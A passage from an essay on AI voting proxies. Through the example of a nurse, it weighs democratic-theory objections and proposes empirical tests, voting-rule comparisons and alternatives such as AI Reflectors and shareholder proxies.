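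An evaluation should therefore look at the votes where the proxy departed from what its owner had said she wanted, and check the reasons it gave her. Revel and Pénigaud (2025), in *AI-Facilitated Collective Judgements*, warn that language models can produce a plausible justification for almost anything, so a plausible reason isn't enough. Suppose the proxy tells the nurse that it voted for the charge because she would save forty minutes a day. Researchers could rerun the vote with traffic figures that show no saving. If the proxy still votes for the charge, the time saving probably wasn't the reason.

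### The chance to object

On a reconstruction of Urbinati's view, the proxy greatly extends the nurse's will, because it votes far more often than she could, but it does not strengthen her judgment. It might even weaken her judgment, because if she protests outside the town hall, the mayor can reply that her own proxy voted for the charge.

Revel and Pénigaud, who draw on Urbinati, make this argument about AI. The claim that a system perfectly embodies what the people want could justify silencing opponents in the name of a will they supposedly share. Revel and Pénigaud therefore worry less about a gap between policy and opinion than about a claim that no gap exists, because that would leave citizens no ground for challenging the result.

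Urbinati's criticism of Rousseau also applies here. The proxy votes on every bill, but somebody else writes the bills. The drafters could have great influence without formally deciding anything, because they choose the options the proxy votes on.

*Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) says that people who want to challenge an automated decision need to know that they can, and need an impartial review by a fixed date, an explanation, and a remedy. For the nurse, this would mean notice before each vote, time to override it, a way to correct a vote that went wrong, and the right to dismiss the proxy and cast her own votes. To test these rights, researchers could insert 100 deliberate mistakes into the votes of volunteers' proxies and count how many the volunteers catch. They may catch few, because checking every vote takes time. If the proxy casts 1,000 votes a year and each notice takes two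 minutes to read, the nurse would need about 33 hours a year to read them all.

A citizen can dismiss her own proxy at any time, but if a million proxies pass a disastrous law, she has nobody to vote out. *Toward Web 4.0* (2026) describes a similar problem in decentralised autonomous organisations, which are online bodies whose members govern them by voting through software. If an AI agent's vote there causes a financial loss, it is unclear whether the model's developer, its operator or the organisation is responsible.

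The proxy would also need a detailed record of the nurse's politics, which threatens the secret ballot. Lavi, who supports such proxies, replies that banks and armies protect their secrets, and that people now care less about political privacy. The second reply is weak because people who post their views on social media choose which ones to share, and the nurse may not want her employer to learn how she would vote on hospital pay.

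### Preferences that people form together

Lazar and Manuali (2024), in *Using LLMs to Enhance Democracy*, object that systems of this kind treat people's preferences as static, because they extrapolate from an initial survey and never let people update their answers. Lazar and Manuali accept that designers could fix this by consulting people repeatedly. The error-free proxy does not need this fix, because it follows the nurse's views from day to day.

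Their deeper objection is that people also change their preferences by dealing with others who disagree with them, and a proxy lets them avoid doing so. The nurse might support a lower charge after a shopkeeper explains how the charge would affect his deliveries. A good enough proxy might predict the result of that conversation too, but Lazar and Manuali think the exchange is valuable in itself, partly because it makes people more willing to compromise. The nurse and the shopkeeper would have no reason to trust each other just because a proxy had correctly forecast the deal they would reach.

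A proxy also chooses among proposals that already exist. The night bus was proposed only because the nurse told her member of parliament about her shifts. Lazar and Manuali similarly argue that new policies often come from people who are active in public life.

Their doubt that the losing side would accept the result is less convincing. It applies to systems in which a language model writes a compromise by a process nobody can inspect. If officials instead counted the proxies' votes, the rule would be as clear as in any election, although a suspicious loser would still want proof that each proxy voted as its owner would have.

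The strength of the objection about forming preferences depends on how citizens form them now. Many already take their views from a party without discussing the issue with an opponent, so a proxy would take little from them. But it might also remove their remaining reasons to take part. Schneier and Sanders call this the most foundational concern about proxies, since people could lose the ability to govern themselves if they stopped practising. Cosmos Institute's *Politics Cannot be Simulated* makes the point with Alexis de Tocqueville's defence of juries. Tocqueville thought juries were slower than judges and more likely to get the law wrong, but valued them because they taught citizens to take responsibility. Lazar and Manuali conclude that AI representatives are worth testing, although the idea seems bad to them on first principles.

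### Predictions that make themselves true

Constructivists would ask whether the proxy helps to create the views it reports. Suppose the nurse is undecided about a bill, and the proxy shows her its prediction before it votes. She comes to support the bill if the proxy describes her as someone who cares about clean air, and to oppose it if the proxy describes her as someone who is tired of paying fees. Either prediction would turn out to be right, so the developer could choose her vote without making the proxy any less accurate.

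In Saward's terms, the developer would be making a representative claim whose object is the proxy's profile of the nurse and whose audience is the council. His test can be reconstructed as whether she accepts the profile under fair conditions, which would require that she be able to read it and reply that it is wrong about her.

Researchers can measure this influence by asking a random half of owners for their views straight away and showing the other half their proxies' predictions first. If 50 per cent of the first group support the bill and 65 per cent of the second do, the predictions are changing owners' views, which an accuracy score would not show. They should also repeat the test over several years, because Schneier and Sanders warn that people who come to believe an AI's version of their preferences could lose their own convictions or drift towards extreme views.

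The profile may also rest on a narrow idea of what a citizen is. *The Democratic Ontology Deficit* (Ceresa and Ceresa, 2026) argues that people act in public life in roles that give them responsibilities, relationships and purposes. After a fight at a school, for instance, a pupil, a teacher and the head each need different advice because they have different duties. A model that leaves out these roles may treat the school's rules as optional.

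To test for this, Ceresa and Ceresa used contrasting examples to find the patterns of activity inside a language model that correspond to ideas such as honesty and civic role. They measured how strongly each pattern appeared when the model read about situations that did not mention the idea. Honesty scored 0.707, while civic role scored −0.047. In a newer model, Llama 3, honesty rose to 0.905 but the civic scores did not improve. They conclude that the models by default treat people as independent individuals.

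The three models tested were small and already old in 2026, and the experiment did not involve proxies. A proxy could also share this bias and still predict every vote correctly, so the finding matters more for how a proxy would describe its owner and explain her votes. An evaluation should include cases where an owner's preference and judgment conflict, and check that the proxy reports both.

### Perfect ballots and different winners

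Sceptics could grant that every proxy is perfect and still deny that the proxies together show what the city wants. In an example adapted from Revel and Pénigaud, seven proxies rank three traffic schemes:

| Proxies | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Charge | Tram | Bypass |
| 2 | Tram | Bypass | Charge |
| 1 | Bypass | Tram | Charge |

If the scheme with the most first choices wins, the city gets the charge. Under the Borda count, which also gives points for second choices, the tram wins by nine points to eight.

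Some online consultations use another rule, called *bridging*, which favours statements that opposing groups both support. Suppose 80 per cent of Democrats and 10 per cent of Republicans approve of one statement, while 30 per cent of Democrats and 35 per cent of Republicans approve of another. The second wins because its support in the less favourable group is higher (30 per cent compared with 10). But if the groups are the same size, the first has more support overall, at 45 per cent compared with 32.5.

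Riker's theory implies that better predictions would not make the outcome depend less on the voting rule. His defence of elections might also be harder to apply to a legislature of proxies, because he valued votes mainly as a way to remove officials, and such a legislature has none. However, proxies that voted on each issue separately would prevent the Ostrogorski paradox, in which a party wins although most voters oppose each of its policies. An evaluation should count the same predicted ballots under several reasonable voting rules and publish how often the winner changes. Riker's objection has little practical force if the winner rarely changes.

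### AI politicians

The philosopher Theodore Lechterman compares personal proxies with other plans to automate politics in *The Perfect Politician*. In a 2021 survey by his university, 51 per cent of European respondents supported replacing at least some politicians with AI. Support was over 75 per cent among Chinese respondents but only 31 per cent among British ones. A chatbot called Alisa challenged Vladimir Putin for the Russian presidency in 2018, and developers in New Zealand built one called SAM with similar aims.

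Lechterman thinks that people who plan to elect chatbots underestimate a politician's job, which includes negotiating compromises, managing staff, sitting on committees and meeting people with problems. He argues that Hidalgo's plan to replace politicians with personal bots wrongly assumes that politicians only process citizens' preferences, when they may also have expertise and judgment that most citizens lack. He also thinks the plan neglects public debate, in which people test their opinions against other people's reasons.

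Lechterman then imagines an "algocrat", an AI that rules by its own judgment of justice and the common good. People who value democracy only for its results would have to prefer the algocrat if it governed better. People who value democracy because it treats citizens as equals might also struggle to object, since the algocrat would not be a person ranked above others. Lechterman thinks a better objection is that citizens would feel alienated from laws that did not come from their own agency, but he is unsure how much weight this deserves. The nurse's proxy is a less extreme case, because the laws would depend on her preferences even though she would have done nothing to bring them about.

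### A reflection that citizens can reject

Revel and Pénigaud propose a more modest use of AI. Their "AI Reflectors" would work in two steps:

1. Each citizen privately writes what she thinks about an open question. A language model asks her to explain herself, and can offer facts, objections and other people's experiences. She can then revise what she wrote.
2. A language model summarises everyone's answers, including where they agree, where they cannot agree, and why.

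They compare the summary to a compass, which helps people find their way without fixing the route. They reject the idea that a collective will exists independently of any procedure for finding it, so they offer each summary as one reasonable but fallible picture of the public. It gains authority only if people recognise themselves in it, and they are free to reject it. This kind of summary fits Urbinati's theory much better than a voting proxy does, because it gives citizens something to argue about and leaves decisions to institutions they can hold to account.

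It also answers part of Lazar and Manuali's objection, since people can change their minds as they write, though they do so alone with a machine. Revel and Pénigaud accept that citizens' assemblies are better at forming a group that takes joint responsibility for its proposals. They also admit that nobody can fully trace how a language model reached its summary, which is one of their reasons for not making the results binding. Scale is another difficulty, since earlier systems of this kind worked with groups of about five people, or split 100 people into groups of at most twenty.

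### Advice without a vote

Supporters of proxies could avoid many of these objections by letting the proxy advise the nurse while she casts the vote. She would keep the right to decide, but if the proxy has filled in answers to all 300 questions on a ballot, she will probably accept most of them unread. Researchers should record how often owners change the suggested answers, and whether they do so less over time. Advice can also shape her views, as any other prediction can. A program that explains what a bill would do to night workers would be safer for her than one that tells her she opposes it.

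According to Racket's *Do You Know What Your Representatives Are Voting on Next?* (2026), Ryan Campbell built Live Democracy, a small Minneapolis website, to show people upcoming votes that could affect them. AI tools summarise each bill, residents mark their support or opposition, and Campbell takes the totals to City Hall by hand.

Larger projects collect opinions for officials. PYMNTS's *Google Helps Local Governments Communicate Via AI* (2026) reports that Bowling Green, Kentucky, gathered the views of 8,000 residents for a 25-year growth plan, and that cities including Chattanooga and Riverside are starting similar projects with Google's tools. Residents in these projects express their own views, and officials still decide. Lazar and Manuali cite evidence that language models capture common opinions better than rare ones, so the summaries need checking. A summary of 8,000 residents'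 views could easily leave out the few cleaners who need a bus before six.

### Are shareholders an easier case?

Schneier and Sanders expect that AI proxies might first vote outside government, for example with company shares held by investment funds. Many people own shares through these funds, and the fund managers usually vote on their behalf without knowing what they want. Some funds now let investors choose a voting policy, but Fulay and colleagues report that only 2 per cent of eligible investors joined a pilot at the fund manager Vanguard. Investors who join must pick from a few ready-made policies, much as voters pick from a few parties.

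Fulay and colleagues propose giving each investor an AI representative that learns her views, votes on each proposal, tells her how it voted and why, and lets her correct it. It would act as a delegate, at least at first. Investor voting is an easier case than politics. The AI representative would replace a manager who knows little about the investor, and it would take less away from investors because most do not vote at present. Votes also depend on how much each person has invested, so nobody expects them to be equal.

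The aggregation problem remains, because a fund can either divide its votes as its investors' proxies do or cast them all with the majority. Suppose three funds each hold 100 shares in a company, and their investors' proxies vote on a climate plan:

| Fund | Proxy votes for | Proxy votes against | Fund's votes if the majority decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 40 | 100 for |
| 2 | 60 | 40 | 100 for |
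| 3 | 10 | 90 | 100 against |
| Total | 130 | 170 | 200 for, 100 against |

The plan fails if the funds divide their votes and passes if they don't, although every proxy predicted its owner correctly.

The proposal still needs real trials, and Fulay and colleagues call for pilots with fund managers. *Toward Web 4.0* reviews five AI systems for governing decentralised organisations and reports that none had been used in a live organisation with real stakes. A shareholder pilot could show whether investors read the explanations, correct mistakes and become more or less involved over time. It would be weaker evidence of whether citizens would accept laws made this way, because an investor who dislikes the result can sell her shares, while the nurse would have to move to another city.
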